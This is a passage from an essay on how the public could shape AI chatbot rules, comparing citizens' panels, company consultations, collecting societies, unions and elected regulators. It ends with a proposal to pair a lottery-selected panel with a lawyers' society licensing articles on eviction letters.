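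Hitzig and colleagues made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria for each request. In the hiring example, it includes the legal warning but leaves out the moral objection and the neutral tone. They warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. The full version keeps the disagreements, so readers can look up what a minority asked for.

In a follow-up study with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 models generally met about two of the four criteria in the short version. The company presents the scores as a diagnostic tool and has not promised to raise them. But the data are public, so outsiders can test later models against them. The housing lawyers could use the same format to write criteria for eviction letters and publish each new model's score.

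### Forums where people talk to one another

Participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises never discussed the questions together. Meta has paid for something closer to a citizens' panel, a 2023 forum on generative AI organized with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, answered a survey, read briefing materials, talked in small groups, questioned experts and then answered the survey again. This method, called deliberative polling, shows how people's opinions change once they know more about a subject.

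Most participants in Meta's forum thought chatbots should be allowed to use past conversations to improve their answers, and to seem human, if the company informed users. These findings could guide a product team, but they also suited a company that wanted to build such features. Meta had not agreed in advance to follow the results, so a change that matched them would be weak evidence that the forum had caused it. In 2025 the Stanford lab organized a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Having several sponsors makes it harder for one company to choose all the questions, though the companies may share an interest in avoiding certain questions.

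CIP's Global Dialogues consult more widely and more often. Since 2024 the project has regularly surveyed roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries about AI. They answer in their own words and vote on one another's answers. Repeating the survey can show whether opinions change as new models appear. A non-profit chooses the questions. But participants must be online, and no developer has to respond to what they say.

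Local governments have also begun to use panels to decide how they will use AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations on the county government's use of AI. They worked more than 1,000 hours in total, an average of more than 25 hours each, while participants in Anthropic's exercise cast a few dozen votes each. The county can act on the recommendations because it decides what its own staff may do, but it has no such power over how a private landlord's chatbot writes letters.

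Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published its proposals in 2026, wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In July it sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process unrelated to CIP's similarly named project.

### Three objections to panels

Critics object that whoever pays for a panel can decide what it discusses. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, cite interviews suggesting that AI companies tend to hold quick consultations on narrow questions and seldom let the public help set the agenda. Meta, for example, could ask whether chatbots should seem human without asking whether it should build them at all. An organizer can also influence a panel by choosing the experts and briefing materials.

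Defenders reply that the sponsor need not set the agenda. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens who have served on earlier panels chooses the topics for new ones. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, call for an assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. The essay is about how fast companies should develop AI, but its reasoning also applies to chatbots. If a company hires the evaluators and sets the standards, neither its rivals nor tenants have much reason to trust the verdict. An independent assembly would still need money, and the funder might try to influence it. Having several funders and a fixed budget that none of them could withdraw would help.

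Another objection is that nobody can vote the members out. The bricklayer has an equal chance of being on the panel, but if he isn't on it, he has no control over those who are. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that after several weekends studying a subject, panel members may hold different opinions from the people they resemble. Expecting everyone else to accept their decision then means asking for blind deference.

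Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) defends lotteries as a democratic way to choose representatives. Panel members don't need campaign donors, and they return to ordinary life under the rules they helped make. An elected board member at a collecting society might stay for decades, as SGAE's chairman did. Short terms make capture harder but don't answer Lafont's objection. A panel can answer it better by publishing its evidence and reasons, so that outsiders can judge whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

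Critics also point out that a panel's recommendations are usually advisory. In 2019 President Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but he rejected some of them and the government weakened others. Defenders can point to Ireland, where a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly had no power to change the law, but parliament had to consider its report, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. AI companies have no comparable procedure. A company could promise to adopt a panel's recommendation unless its board published reasons for refusing, though the company would still make the final decision.

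### The four tests compared

The table applies the tests of a real voice to five kinds of body. In the last row, "elected regulator" means an official who is directly elected or who answers to an elected legislature. That row describes what such a regulator could do about AI if the law gave it the power.

| Body | Inclusion | Choosing and removing representatives | Effect on the developer | Checking |
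|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' panel | Good, if everyone affected has a chance of selection | No, a lottery chooses and members leave after a fixed term | Advisory, unless someone has agreed to act on the result | Can question experts, but usually disbands before any change |
| Company consultation | Depends on whom the company recruits | No | A few documented changes, at the company's discretion | Partial, through public data and rules |
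| Collecting society | Rightholders, many of whom have no vote | Yes, for members with a vote | Payment and control over data, but no general rules of behavior | Can audit payments more easily than answers |
| Union | Workers in one trade | Yes, usually with equal votes | Binding contracts, so far mostly with employers that use AI | Members can see and report some breaches at work |
| Elected regulator | Voters in one country or state | Yes | Could bind every developer that sells there | Could demand documents and inspect models |

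The evidence only partly supports the idea that panels resemble the public but lack power, while contributors' bodies have power but leave out everyone else. Panels and consultations can leave people out too. Anthropic's exercise excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, and OpenAI's excluded those who could not read English. A small panel may also, by chance, include none of the people most affected. If 2 percent of adults faced eviction, a random panel of 40 would have a 45 percent chance of including none of them.

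Organizations that represent contributors have had less power over AI developers than one might expect. The Hollywood unions won binding rules from studios rather than AI developers, and GEMA needed a court to restrict what Suno's model may output. Neither obtained a general rule about how a chatbot treats people. The two company consultations did lead to changes in such rules, though the participants had no power.

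Having no power is still not an advantage, because a company may gladly accept advice about a rule it doesn't mind changing but is more likely to need pressure when the change costs money. Anthropic and OpenAI could choose suggestions that cost them little, such as a principle on disability rights or clearer wording on political speeches. The housing lawyers want a rule that could drive letting agencies to a rival. On present evidence, consultations cover broader subjects and contributors' bodies have stronger terms, but neither has made a large developer accept an expensive general rule.

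An elected regulator does best in the table, at least on paper, because it combines the reach of a law with officials whom voters can remove. Voters sometimes use this power, as in November 2025, when Georgia's voters removed two members of the state commission that regulates electricity prices. But elections cover many issues at once, and companies can spend to influence them. A regulator also answers only to its own voters, so a tenant in a country without such a regulator would have to hope that the developer applied the same rules everywhere.

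### The power to organize and object

Cohen and Suzor argue that the public needs "contestability", meaning ways to challenge decisions a company has already made, as well as participation and deliberation. They reason that people will always disagree about what the public interest requires and that any consultation will miss something.

The argument is that people outside the process need a way to reopen the question, because surveys and discussion can both overlook harm or disagreement. A survey finds the most popular answer, but most people may not notice a harm that falls on a small group. Discussion can hide disagreement if confident speakers dominate or if the organizers treat silence as consent. The prospect of a challenge also gives a company a reason to listen before it decides.

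Cohen and Suzor give the example of robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments that people often did not owe. People complained to the department, campaigned on social media and brought a class action. Journalists, an ombudsman, Senate committees and finally a royal commission investigated. Most Australians never received such a demand, so a survey of 1,000 people could easily have missed the problem. Those who did receive one knew something was wrong and had several places to complain.

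In their account, contestability has three main requirements. People must be able to organize, because one tenant rarely has the time or expertise to challenge a developer. Power must be divided, so that someone other than the company's managers can review a decision. And people need information that the company does not control. The bricklayer lacks all three. He may not know that a chatbot wrote his letter, he has no contract with the developer, and an appeals process for users would not cover him.

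Formally dividing power is not enough. In 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then gave way when employees and investors pressed for his return. Cohen and Suzor think the board weakened its position by failing to explain its decision clearly. They also describe companies bypassing their advisers. Most members of an ethics board at Axon, a police equipment maker, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-armed drones without consulting them. A panel with a veto over model behavior would therefore need secure terms of office and would have to give reasons that outsiders could understand.

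The main difficulty with this approach is that organizing costs money, so it can favour those who already have influence. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that technology companies give more attention to groups that represent major sources of revenue. If anyone could challenge a chatbot's rules, an association of letting agents might have lawyers ready the same week, before tenants had organized. Cohen and Suzor recommend investing in the capacity of public interest groups and opening formal channels to any group that meets objective criteria, not only those a company invites.

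They are probably right that the power to object matters more than consultation once a company has refused to act. The bricklayer cannot enforce a survey result, but a complaint that a regulator must investigate could change the letter. Consultation can still reach people who would never join a campaign, and it can find problems before anyone loses a home. An organized group also needs some evidence that it speaks for more than its own activists, and a well-designed panel can provide that evidence.

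### Joining a panel to a bargaining body

If panels lack power and contributors' bodies lack a mandate from the public, combining them makes sense. The choirs' data intermediary partly did this, but it consulted only singers and did not give them a binding vote.

Cohen and Suzor discuss laws that would let data cooperatives negotiate with AI developers over how they collect and use data. The laws would also let people whose data is at stake bring a claim in good faith if their representatives refused to enforce a contract. Under the housing lawyers' plan, the society might ignore a breach in return for a higher fee, and a right to bring claims would address that danger. But it would not help the bricklayer, because none of his data went into the model.

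Another of their suggestions, which might help the bricklayer, is to give public interest groups the right to enforce the contracts under which public bodies buy AI. Suppose a council bought a chatbot for its housing office under a contract that required fair letters to tenants. A tenants' charity could go to court if the chatbot's letters left out the right to contest an eviction. The bricklayer would benefit if the council were his landlord, but not if he rented privately.

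None of these designs lets a randomly selected panel of the public decide what a contributors' body asks for. The housing lawyers' society could try this. An independent organization would select 40 people by lottery, reserving perhaps ten places for tenants who had recently received an eviction notice and some for small landlords. The panel would hear from lawyers, letting agents and the developer, then decide what the chatbot must tell landlords. The society would negotiate the price and sign the licence, but could not drop the panel's condition without asking the panel.

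This would give the panel a partner that can withhold articles, sign a contract and sue. It would give the lawyers a better answer to the charge that they are only seeking clients. The developer might also find it more embarrassing to refuse a condition from a cross-section of the public than one from a professional group. But the panel would not make the articles more valuable. If the developer would lose more by accepting the condition than by doing without the articles, it would still refuse, unless bad publicity or the threat of a law made up the difference.

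The lawyers would also have to accept a lower fee because of a condition they did not choose. Some would, but a society whose largest members are publishers might vote against the whole arrangement. If contributors wanted to bargain together over model behavior, a government could exempt them from competition law only if they gave a public panel a say. Those who wanted only payment could have a simpler exemption.

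The panel would need to continue in some form after the society signed the licence. A new group could meet each year before the licence was renewed, with some members staying on to explain the previous group's decisions. It would choose the auditor and see the test results. If the developer offered an extra £100,000 to replace the sentence about tenants' rights with a link at the bottom of the letter, the society would have to put the offer to the panel. Members who had received such letters could say whether they would have noticed the link.
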